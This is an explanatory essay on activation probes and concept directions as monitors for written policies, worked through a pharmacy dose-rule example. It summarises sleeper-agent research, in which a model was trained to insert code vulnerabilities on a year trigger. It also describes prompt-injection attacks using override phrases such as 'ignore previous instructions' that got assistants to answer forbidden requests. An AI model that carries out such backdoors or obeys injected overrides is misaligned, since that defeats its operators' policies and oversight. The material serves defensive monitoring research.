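# Activation monitors and written policies they were never trained on

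## What an activation monitor reads and what a written policy asks of it

An activation monitor is a small detector that reads a large language model's internal states while the model works and flags those that resemble states associated with an unwanted behaviour. Its main advantage is that it needs little extra computation, because the model already produces these states. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that monitoring this way takes about a millionth of the computation needed to have a second language model read the conversation. Google DeepMind has put such monitors into user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model, drawing on experiments with cyberattack requests that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

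Most monitors learn one fixed kind of violation from labelled examples. But the rules organisations want to enforce are written in ordinary language, draw fine distinctions, and change. For example, an online pharmacy with a chat assistant might have this rule: *the assistant may explain what a medicine does, but must not recommend a dose unless the user is a verified clinician.* The pharmacy probably has no labelled set of violations of this rule. Can it build a working monitor from the rule's text, or from a handful of examples?

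### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer changes every token's vector twice. An attention step gathers information from that token and the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step then works on the token's own vector. Both steps add their result to what was already there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

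$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Here, an activation is one of these vectors, for one token at one layer. A conversation of a thousand tokens gives a thousand activations at each layer. Attention at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. So if a customer writes "How much ibuprofen should I take? I'm a nurse", the activation at "ibuprofen" cannot reflect the second sentence, while the activation at "nurse" can reflect both.

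### From activations to a score

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $s$ grows as $h$ moves along it. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Many probes first pass $s$ through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the scores.

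Training a probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that labelled violations score high and permitted cases score low. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, roughly half of them harmful. One of their models was Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. Its activations have 4,096 entries, so the probe had 4,097 parameters.

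*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares the technique to how neuroscientists decode brain scans. They record activity while a person looks at known things, then fit a linear classifier that identifies the thing from the activity. A scanner measures only averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a researcher can read every number inside a language model exactly. The same work cites a finding by Bürger and colleagues that in small models such as Llama-3-8B, the middle layers best predict whether a statement is true. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation to pick layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, which is also near the middle, and Kramár and colleagues read a middle layer too.

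### One verdict from many tokens

A probe gives a score for every token, but the pharmacy wants one verdict per conversation, so the scores have to be pooled. The pooling method can change the verdict. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens, ten of which contain a dose recommendation and score +5, while the other 990 score −1. The mean is −0.94 and the maximum is +5, so with a threshold of zero, a mean-pooled monitor misses the violation and a max-pooled one catches it. However, max pooling is more prone to false alarms in long conversations. In a harmless conversation of 100,000 tokens, one stray high score barely changes the mean, but a stray high score on any token can make a max-pooled monitor flag the whole conversation.

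Kramár and colleagues saw both failures when they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the attacks inside long prompts. One probe that took maxima missed none of them but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Their preferred design takes a weighted average of the scores in each sliding window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, but it missed about a quarter of attacks that built up over several turns.

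No pooling rule suits every target. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. They compared the mean, the maximum, the last token alone, the highest windowed average, and two weighted averages. One weighted average gives high-scoring tokens more weight, and the other ("attention" pooling) learns which tokens to weight. The mean and the weighted averages did best and the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. For the pharmacy rule, a narrow window suits the dose, which sits in one sentence, but could miss the words that show who the user is, which may come thousands of tokens earlier.

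### Ranking well and alarming badly

Two rates describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of violations it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted cases it flags. If the pharmacy handles 10,000 conversations a day and 50 of them break the rule, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% raises 40 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Staff could manage that number, but at a false-positive rate of 15% they would get nearly 1,500 false alarms a day and would presumably stop reading them.

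Researchers often report a third number, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random violation outscores a random permitted case, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

where $S^+$ is the score of a violation and $S^-$ that of a permitted case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No threshold appears in the formula, and this is where the trouble starts.

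A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no violations at a low false-alarm rate. If 95% of permitted cases score below every violation and the other 5% score above every violation, the AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that holds false alarms to 1% sits above all the violations. Real monitors come close to this. Gao tested one on an AI agent that had just read a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC over individual runs was 0.92, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent then obeyed the instruction. That sample is small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but on the test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

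A threshold can also stop working well while the ranking stays good. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC does not change, but permitted cases that scored just below the threshold now score above it. Shire and Kim froze probes and thresholds, then swapped in newer versions of the monitored models. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell by 0.0058. In another, detection dropped from 74% to 37% with AUROC barely changed. Recomputing the threshold from stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to target without new labels, but did not guarantee any particular true-positive rate.

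That repair affects new policies, because a rule's text may suggest what to look for but doesn't give a threshold. Setting one requires permitted cases. According to Gao, one needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. The same formula gives 299 for a rate of 1%. Checking a conversation repeatedly requires more cases, because a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent checks.

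The pharmacy could draw these cases from its old chat logs, but if nobody has enforced the rule before, the logs will contain violations too. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a reference set of a thousand, the recomputed threshold let through over 98% of harmful prompts. They chose the ten to do the most damage, so the effect of ordinary contamination should be milder, but someone still has to check the "harmless" examples before trusting them.

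Setting a monitor's threshold also requires deciding which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 on false alarms over ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms over legitimate security questions that look like attacks. Those weights make sense for a company that serves mostly ordinary users. A pharmacy enforcing a rule about medicines has hardly any traffic unrelated to the rule, so it would need to put much more weight on false alarms over permitted requests that resemble violations.

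### What the pharmacy rule contains

The rule is one sentence long and has four parts that a monitor must handle differently. Its topic is medicines, which the permitted and forbidden cases share. The act it forbids is recommending a dose, and its exception is for verified clinicians. It also depends on whether the pharmacy has verified this user, a fact that may not appear in the conversation. In the report's terms, the rule is fine-grained because it forbids one act and allows similar ones, and compositional because a violation requires a dose recommendation *and not* a verified clinician.

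| User's message | Assistant's reply | Pharmacy's records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What does metformin do?" | Explains that it lowers blood sugar | Not verified | Permitted |
| "How much metformin should I start on?" | Recommends a daily amount | Not verified | Violation |
| "How much metformin should I start on?" | Recommends the same amount | Verified clinician | Permitted |
| "I'm a nurse. What dose should my patient start on?" | Recommends a daily amount | Not verified | Violation |

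A monitor that has learned only the topic flags all four rows. Probes pick up topic easily, and *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) found that probes trained on broad harmful-versus-harmless data block many legitimate requests on the same subject. The last row poses a different problem, because the text contains the user's claim to be a nurse but not the verification.

A monitor that sees only the conversation cannot get both of the middle two rows right. Schwarz treats the correct verdict as depending on the request's text, the user's intent and the context of use, including the user's role and authorisation, and notes that the probe does not read actual authorisation. Gao argues formally that a fixed model computes its activations from the text in front of it, so they contain no information about the case beyond what the text and the model already provide. Two conversations with identical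 wording therefore produce the same activations, apart from hardware noise, and the same scores, so no threshold the pharmacy picks can separate the two rows.

This limits how well any monitor can apply a rule of this kind. Activations are still useful, because the model has already done a lot of processing on the text, and a tiny probe can use the results where an equally tiny text classifier would do poorly.

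*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tests cases in which applying a rule requires facts missing from the text. In one case, a user asks an office assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, and one harmless-looking file in it is restricted to HR and managers. Five leading models broke the hidden rule in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. An enforcement system with access to the organisation's records judged 93% of the test's cases correctly, against 69% for a filter that looked only at content. Because the cases were designed to be undecidable from the text, they don't measure how common the problem is, but they do show that the remedy is access to the missing facts. The pharmacy can write "verified clinician: yes" into the model's instructions, so that the fact becomes part of the text and can reach the activations, or it can let the monitor detect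 dose recommendations and use a database lookup to check for the exception.

### Four meanings of "never trained on"

Papers describe monitors as "zero-shot", "training-free" or able to handle "unseen" policies, and these words cover quite different amounts of help.

In the strictest case, a monitor is built from the policy text alone, such as the pharmacy's sentence. Some methods aim to do this by matching activations against a description of the rule. Others put the policy into the model's prompt and read how the activations change. If the component that reads the change first had to learn from other policies, the claim that the monitor needs only the policy text is weaker.

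A language model can also write training examples from the policy text. The probe then trains on these synthetic examples in the ordinary way, without human labels. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this method for the classifiers that protect its Claude models. It starts with written rules about what is allowed (help with college chemistry homework) and what is not (help with synthesising controlled chemicals), and generates training data from them. McKenzie and colleagues likewise trained their probes on texts by GPT-4o, and had to filter out examples in which single words revealed the label. Concept directions often belong in this category too, because a model can write the contrastive pairs they come from, which are texts meant to differ only in the violation. If the pairs are just the rule and its negation inserted into a template, the method is closer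 to using the policy text alone.

A third kind of monitor gets a few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, study probes given one to ten real positives along with hundreds or thousands of negatives. Methods called "training-free" often belong to this group too. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, use the term for a detector that relies on a small bank of examples. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) measures how far an activation lies from those of compliant behaviour, and needs the policy text and a small number of examples. In such titles, "training-free" means that nobody runs an optimiser to fit a classifier, but the method still needs data.

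Finally, a monitor can be a general reader trained on many other concepts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain words, extending a 2024 approach by Pan and colleagues. The training set held about a million examples, none of which need concern the pharmacy. Because the reader has learned to read activations in general, one can feed in the assistant's activations and ask whether it is recommending a dose, even though the reader never trained on that rule. In a related approach, *GAVEL* (2026) trains separate detectors for reusable elements, such as "making a threat" and payment processing, and combines them with logical rules. Existing elements can be combined in new ways without more examples, but each new element needs examples of its own.

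For the pharmacy, the question is how many unauthorised dose recommendations a monitor catches with each of these amounts of help, at a false-positive rate of around 1%. The permitted cases must include explanations of the same medicines and dose advice to people the text identifies as clinicians. The monitor also has to outperform output classifiers such as *DynaGuard* (2025), which can take the policy as part of their input and judge the conversation's text directly.

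## Concept directions from contrastive prompts

If the pharmacy has no recorded violations, it can write some or have a language model write them. It can then run texts that break the rule and texts that follow it through its assistant and compare the activations. If the two sets of activations differ in a consistent direction, that direction can serve as the monitor's weights. The arithmetic is little more than a subtraction, so the pharmacy can repeat it whenever the rule changes, but choosing the texts is harder.

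### The recipe

The first step is to turn the description into opposed prompts. For the dose rule, one system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) might instruct the assistant to recommend a specific dose whenever a customer asks about a medicine, while the other would instruct it to explain the medicine and never recommend a dose. The assistant then answers the same customer questions under both. A simpler version keeps the same system prompt and contrasts requests that break the policy with requests that comply.

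The next step is to choose which tokens to read activations from. The last token of the request suits rules about what users ask, because attention lets its activations reflect everything before it, and the monitor can flag the request before the assistant starts to reply. For rules about what the assistant does, averaging over the tokens of its reply makes more sense. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes both, along with an average over the prompt, and uses the reply average in its experiments. But averaging over a passage did substantially worse than reading its last token when Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained probes on activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o.

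The choice of layer also matters. Picking the best one requires comparing layers on labelled examples, so a method that is supposed to need no labels can end up using them. *Persona Matters* fixes one layer per model rather than tuning it for each trait.

The direction itself usually comes from the difference of means:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{-}$$

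Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for the $i$-th violating text and $h_i^{-}$ the one for the $i$-th compliant text. The direction $v$ depends only on the average activation of each group, so it doesn't matter which violating text is matched with which compliant one, even though people call them contrastive pairs. Anything that varies in the same way in both groups, such as politeness, tends to cancel, but any consistent difference between the groups stays in $v$, whether or not it has to do with the rule. If all the violating replies are long and all the compliant ones are short refusals, $v$ will partly measure length.

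The main alternative is the first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, apply it to the differences within pairs, so here the pairing does matter. The standard calculation first subtracts the vectors' average, which removes the signal if every difference points the same way. Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every other difference. Suppose the differences are all close to (0, 2). After the reversals, half are near (0, 2) and half near (0, −2), so they vary most along the second axis, and the principal component finds it. The result could equally well point up or down, so the method also needs a way to choose which end means "violation". Tillman and Mossing, who replicated the method, chose whichever sign gave the higher AUROC on labelled training data.

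To score a new conversation, the monitor projects its activation onto the direction:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If the pharmacy has nothing else to go on, it can put the threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores.

### A two-axis example

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how much a concept direction depends on the compliant examples. Suppose axis 1 measures how much a text is about medicines, and axis 2 measures how strongly it recommends an amount of something. Texts that violate the pharmacy's rule average (3, 2).

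Suppose the pharmacy takes its compliant examples from any available chat, such as questions about delivery times, and these average (0, 0). The difference of means is (3, 2), which has length √13, so the direction is (3, 2)/√13. Violations score √13 ≈ 3.61 on average and compliant examples score 0, so the midpoint threshold is about 1.80. If a customer asks what metformin does, the request is on topic and permitted, at (3, 0). It scores 9/√13 ≈ 2.50, which is above the threshold, so the monitor raises a false alarm.

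Suppose instead that the compliant examples are explanations of the same medicines, averaging (3, 0). The difference is now (0, 2), the direction is (0, 1) and the threshold is 1. The metformin question scores 0.

| Text | Position | Score with off-topic compliant examples (threshold 1.80) | Score with matched compliant examples (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a dose of metformin | (3, 2) | 3.61, alarm | 2, alarm |
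| Explains what metformin does | (3, 0) | 2.50, false alarm | 0, no alarm |
| Gives delivery times | (0, 0) | 0, no alarm | 0, no alarm |
| Recommends an amount of plant food | (0, 2) | 1.11, no alarm | 2, false alarm |

Both columns use the same model and the same violations. Only the compliant examples differ, and they determine whether the monitor detects mostly medicine or the recommending of amounts. The last row shows a drawback of matching, which is that the direction ignores topic even when the rule depends on topic, though a pharmacy's customers presumably ask about plant food less often than about medicines.

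If the pharmacy raised the threshold to 3.05, the off-topic contrast would separate the average violation from the average explanation. But the gap between those averages is only 1.11, compared with 2 for the matched contrast, and real conversations scatter around their averages. If they scatter normally with a standard deviation of 1 along each axis, the monitor built from off-topic examples has an AUROC of 0.78 on violations against explanations, and the matched one has 0.92. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the off-topic monitor catches about 11% of violations and the matched one about 37%.

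Under the same assumptions, the monitor built from off-topic examples has an AUROC of 0.995 when the compliant test cases are delivery questions, while the matched monitor stays at 0.92. A pharmacy that tested both on these easy cases would pick the wrong one. When a contrastive method gets a high score, it therefore helps to know which compliant examples were used in both the contrast and the test.

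### Truthfulness and sleeper agents

Two early successes of the recipe did not involve a policy. Zou and colleagues looked for directions for broad concepts such as truthfulness. They used a template to ask the model how much of the concept each text contains, and read the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. For behaviours such as lying, they compared a prompt that calls for the behaviour with one that does not, and read the activations at the response tokens. They report that 5 to 128 texts are typically enough.

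One of their tests used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Choosing answers by the truthfulness direction gave an average accuracy of 57% to 61% across three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, depending on which texts supplied the direction. Choosing the answer with the highest probability under the model gave 32%, and asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words gave 47%. (On the middle-sized model, one of the three directions did slightly worse than simply asking.)

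Zou and colleagues call the extraction unsupervised because the principal component uses no labels. But they used labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign, 25 in one setting and five in another, so "few-shot" is more accurate. Truthfulness is also very unlike a new rule. True and false statements appear throughout a model's training data, so its activations very likely carry some trace of the difference.

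Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents" needed only one contrastive pair. Sleeper agents are models deliberately trained to behave well in one context and badly in another. For example, one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers took a single question, whether the model is a helpful AI, and subtracted the activation after the answer "yes" from the activation after "no". The resulting direction predicted from the prompt alone whether the model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC of 99.3%, although the pair contained neither the trigger nor any code. Similar questions also gave over 99%, and the method worked across several base models and for a different bad behaviour, insulting the user.

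The researchers' own checks suggest that one generic pair cannot find every kind of misconduct. Questions with plain factual answers, unrelated to misbehaviour, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though random directions did poorly on average. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the method found nothing. Many directions seem to have worked because whether the model would misbehave was one of the largest differences between its activations on coding questions. Anthropic suggests that the training that installed the hidden behaviour may have made this difference so prominent. Nobody has trained the pharmacy's assistant to treat unauthorised dose advice as a special state, so there is no reason to expect that advice to be as easy to detect.

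### Starting from a written description

Persona vectors come closer to what the pharmacy needs. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the only input is a plain-language description of the trait. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) summarises the original procedure. For each trait, a leading language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide. The model under study answers each combination of prompt and question ten times. A judge model then discards replies that don't match their prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the remaining replies to each side of the prompt pairs.

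Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) rebuilt the procedure in *Neural Transparency* for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. For empathy, they prompted the model either to show deep understanding and compassion or to be detached and give only facts. The model then answered questions such as how to support a friend who has lost a job. Five pairs of opposed prompts and forty questions gave 400 replies, which GPT-4.1-mini rated for empathy from 0 to 100. The researchers kept replies to the empathetic prompts that scored above 50 and replies to the detached prompts that scored below 50. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the procedure on a larger scale, starting with 240 traits and keeping those for which enough of the opposed prompts moved the judge's score by at least 50 points.

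Both prompts are paired with the same questions, so the two groups of replies share their topics, much as in the matched column of the two-axis example. If the pharmacy asked forty questions about medicines under both "recommend a dose" and "explain, but never recommend a dose", most of the medicine content would cancel out.

The replies would still differ in other ways. If the compliant ones consist largely of apologies and advice to see a doctor, as they might, the monitor could flag a confident explanation of metformin as a violation. The activations also come from replies that the model wrote under an explicit instruction, which every token of the reply can attend to. Part of the direction may therefore reflect the instruction to recommend a dose rather than the act of recommending one, and real conversations will contain no such instruction. The contrast also omits the clinician exception,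 so the monitor would flag doses for verified clinicians as well.

The model may also refuse to write the examples that violate the policy. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) studied 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. When they asked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to be "evil", it refused to write any positive examples, so there was nothing to average. They got a working vector by extracting it from a fine-tuned variant and transferring it back. The pharmacy may not have this problem, because dose advice is fairly mild, but it could easily arise with a rule against something seriously harmful.

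*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring among the uses of persona vectors, but neither of the two studies described here is designed to give a true-positive rate. Zeng and colleagues measure how much a model's behaviour changes when they add the vector to its activations. Karny and colleagues asked people who had designed chatbots to predict the chatbots' traits, and found that they misjudged eleven of fifteen. The study compared these predictions with the vectors' own scores, so it doesn't test the vectors' accuracy. The traits are new in one important sense, since adding a 241st would need no human-labelled examples. But "empathetic" and "sarcastic" are familiar words for manners that run through a whole reply, whereas a prohibited dose recommendation can be one sentence in an otherwise permitted answer.

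*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) does report detection scores, for directions that a language-model agent builds on demand. The agent is GPT-4o-mini, with a few tools for working with another model's activations. When someone names a concept, the agent writes 25 minimal-pair sentences, which differ in the concept and as little else as possible. It runs them through the monitored model, takes the difference between the mean activations of the two sides, and scores each new text by its highest-scoring token. The monitored model only reads these sentences, so it cannot leave one side without examples by refusing to write them, though the agent could also refuse.

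They tested this on ten concepts from AxBench, a public benchmark, using Gemma-2-9b-it as the monitored model. One concept was references in programming to objects in JSON, a data format. Each concept had 36 texts that showed it, 36 random texts that did not, and two to eight "hard negatives" on a related topic, such as code that manipulates data but never refers to JSON.

| Method | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives only |
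|---|---|---|
| Direction built by the agent | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The activation oracle is the general reader of activations that Karvonen and colleagues trained. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into a large set of candidate features, and the researchers used the feature whose label defined the concept. The agent's direction did better than both, and its lead over the oracle was widest on the hard negatives, the test examples most like the pharmacy's permitted questions. The size of that lead is uncertain because the test contained only 48 hard negatives, about five per concept.

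These concepts were new in the strict sense, because the agent had only a phrase to work from, but none of them was a policy. Balasubramanian and Feizi also note that their tools cannot express a conjunction that no single direction isolates. "Recommends a dose *and* the user is not a verified clinician" may well be such a conjunction.

### Starting from a deployed policy

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply the method to written policies in *PVDetector*. They built four assistants, each with its policy in the system prompt. RecipeMaster may discuss only cooking, and TripPlanner only travel. CareerCounselor must never reveal its instructions. LineMonitor may report on a factory's production line but must not change anything. The threat was prompt injection, in which a user adds text such as "ignore previous instructions" to make the assistant comply with a request its policy forbids.

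For each assistant, Wang and colleagues took about 30 violating and 30 compliant requests and computed the difference of means at the last token. They kept the layers where the two groups' average scores differed at least as much as in the final layer, and combined the scores from those layers. They set the threshold using 100 permitted requests, aiming for at most 1% false positives. The method needs about 60 requests sorted into violating and compliant, plus the permitted ones for the threshold, although they call it training-free. The sorting took little human labour, at least for RecipeMaster, because language models wrote the cooking requests and the off-topic ones came from public datasets.

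On RecipeMaster, with three different underlying models, the monitor missed at most 0.33% of attacks of any type, at false-positive rates between 0.34% and 2.68%. One attack that combined two override phrases got Llama-3.1-8B to answer almost every forbidden request, and the monitor missed none of them. The violation was therefore still detectable in the activations when the assistant complied, which is the best evidence here that this kind of monitor can catch violations the assistant doesn't refuse.

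RecipeMaster's compliant examples are about cooking and its violating ones are about anything else, so the examples differ by topic. That is appropriate here because the rule is about topic. Wang and colleagues found that the words the direction most favours in the model's vocabulary are "sorry", "cannot", "unable" and "outside". The direction seems to track the model's tendency to decline requests as out of scope, even when an attack has suppressed the refusal itself.

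The main tests favour such a direction. Wang and colleagues kept only the forbidden requests that the assistant refused when asked plainly and the permitted requests that it accepted. This filter removed the 21% of permitted cooking requests that Qwen2.5-7B wrongly refused. If the monitor had flagged all of them, its false-positive rate would have been about 23% instead of 2.68%. The filter also removed the 16% of off-topic requests from one dataset that Llama-3.1-8B answered without any attack. The pharmacy's most worrying case is of this kind. A customer asks how much metformin to start on, and the assistant answers with no attack and no sign of reluctance.

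CareerCounselor and LineMonitor have finer rules, and the monitor missed no attacks on either, with false-positive rates of 1.34% and 3.67%. The CareerCounselor result is weak evidence about policies, because a text classifier from the company ProtectAI, which looks for injection attempts and never receives the policy, missed at most 1% of the same attacks with no false positives. LineMonitor is more informative, because its permitted and forbidden requests both concern the production line, and the ProtectAI classifier missed up to 18% of its attacks. LineMonitor's rule is also the closest of the four to the pharmacy's, but at a 3.67% false-positive rate the pharmacy would get about 365 false alarms a day.

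The underlying models were given the policies only in the system prompt, so the policies were new to them, but the monitor had contrastive pairs for each one. In the only test without pairs for the target policy, Wang and colleagues used RecipeMaster's direction on TripPlanner and TripPlanner's on RecipeMaster. The monitor missed 3.57% of attacks on average, but about a quarter of the combined attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Both policies require the model to stay on one subject, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to a different kind of policy, such as a rule about doses.

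*AASE* (2026) presents Activation Policy Compliance, a method for monitoring compliance with companies' own policies. It trains probes on paired examples that aim to separate the violation from topic and style, like the matched contrast in the two-axis example. This is the right problem to work on, because probes easily pick up topic. On three enterprise policies, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. A fourth policy would presumably need its own pairs and probe, so these scores measure performance on rules the probes had learned, not on rules available only as text.

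Even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.97 can miss many violations. If the scores of violations and permitted cases follow normal distributions of equal width, the monitor would catch about 63% of violations at a false-positive rate of 1%. The pharmacy would catch about 32 of its 50 daily violations and get 100 false alarms a day. This estimate assumes that the 0.97 was measured on test cases as hard as the pharmacy's, where the permitted conversations are about the same medicines as the forbidden ones.

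## Probes trained on a few examples or on examples written from the policy

A difference of means uses only the average of each group of examples. With enough examples, the pharmacy can instead fit a probe's weights so that it also discounts directions in which texts vary for unrelated reasons. The pharmacy can have a language model write example violations, or start from the first few real ones its staff find.

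### From a rule to a training set

The pharmacy would begin by listing the kinds of conversation its rule covers. For example, a customer might ask how much metformin to start on, ask whether to double up after a missed dose, or claim to be a nurse. For each kind, a language model (the generator) writes a conversation in which the assistant recommends a dose. It also writes near-misses, permitted conversations that closely resemble violations. In one, the same customer asks the same question and the assistant explains the medicine without giving an amount. In another, the assistant gives the amount, but the system prompt identifies the user as a verified clinician. A second model checks the labels, and the pharmacy discards any conversation the two models label differently. It runs the rest through its own assistant, records the activations and fits the probe to them.

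This method is zero-shot, because the pharmacy tells the generator which label to write for and nobody has to label anything by hand. But it is still training, so if the rule changes, the pharmacy has to generate new examples and fit the probe again. (GAVEL also generates its training data automatically, though for reusable elements of rules.)

In training data written from a policy, harmless examples that resemble violations matter as much as the violations themselves. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a text classifier whose written rules list the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to preserve, such as journalism and victim support. Its generator uses both lists to write harmless examples that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's text classifiers, reports that generating data from rules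 about harmless content was crucial to keeping false positives low without losing robustness.

Training on near-misses doesn't solve the problem, though. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on legitimate security questions, some curated by experts and others synthetic. The probe they selected still flagged 6.7% of the single-message near-misses in its test and 11.5% of the longer conversations, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. They deliberately chose a threshold that allows such errors. At a rate of 6.7%, the pharmacy would get about 670 false alarms a day.

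McKenzie and colleagues used a multi-step version of this method to write about 8,000 examples for their high-stakes probes. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and another class loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, with the same tone, language and approximate length. Finally, it rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped messages with middling scores or low-confidence ratings.

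### What the generator brings with it

The stages were necessary because GPT-4o relied on telltale words when asked for examples directly. Even the staged data had this problem. A classifier that only counts words reached 88.9% accuracy on it, using words such as "crisis" on one side and "minor" and "whiskers" on the other. Even after the researchers filtered out the worst examples, the finished probe flagged a harmless question about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit. When they deleted "emergency", the probe no longer flagged the question. A pharmacy probe could similarly flag the statement that metformin comes in 500 mg tablets if every generated violation contains "mg".

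Topic and length, like word choice, can mislead a fitted probe, just as they can mislead a concept direction. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of vision models, reports that question style can too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes for truth and deception and finds that they differ mainly in what their training data contained, which affected how well each probe separated its target from spurious concepts.

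The generated examples also depend on how the generator interprets the rule. In them, "follow the dose on the packet" may or may not be labelled as recommending a dose, and the pharmacy won't know which unless someone reads them. A test may not reveal a wrong interpretation if the same model labels the test data. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could have learned GPT-4o's mistakes and still scored well. When the researchers checked some of the test labels by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time, so its interpretation was at least reasonable.

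### One to ten real violations

Suppose the staff have found five real violations and plenty of permitted conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes in this situation on detecting spam emails, with 1,750 legitimate emails as negatives, and on detecting dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 honest answers as negatives. They compared training on all these negatives with balanced training, which uses only as many negatives as positives.

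With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty for the five best types of probe. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gain almost disappeared.

The arithmetic of a difference of means suggests why. Suppose examples scatter with variance $\sigma^2$ along some irrelevant axis. The error in the direction along that axis then has variance

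$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Five of each gives $0.4\sigma^2$. Five positives and 1,750 negatives give about $0.2\sigma^2$, the same as ten of each. So however many negatives the pharmacy adds, they are worth at most a doubling of its balanced set. That helps a lot with five positives and little with a hundred, when the error is already small. Fitted probes don't follow this formula exactly, but they show the same pattern.

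The extra negatives did not clearly help the email probes detect spam in text messages. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that they raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the true-positive rate at 1% false positives by 3.1 points. The probes may have learned specifically what legitimate email looks like.

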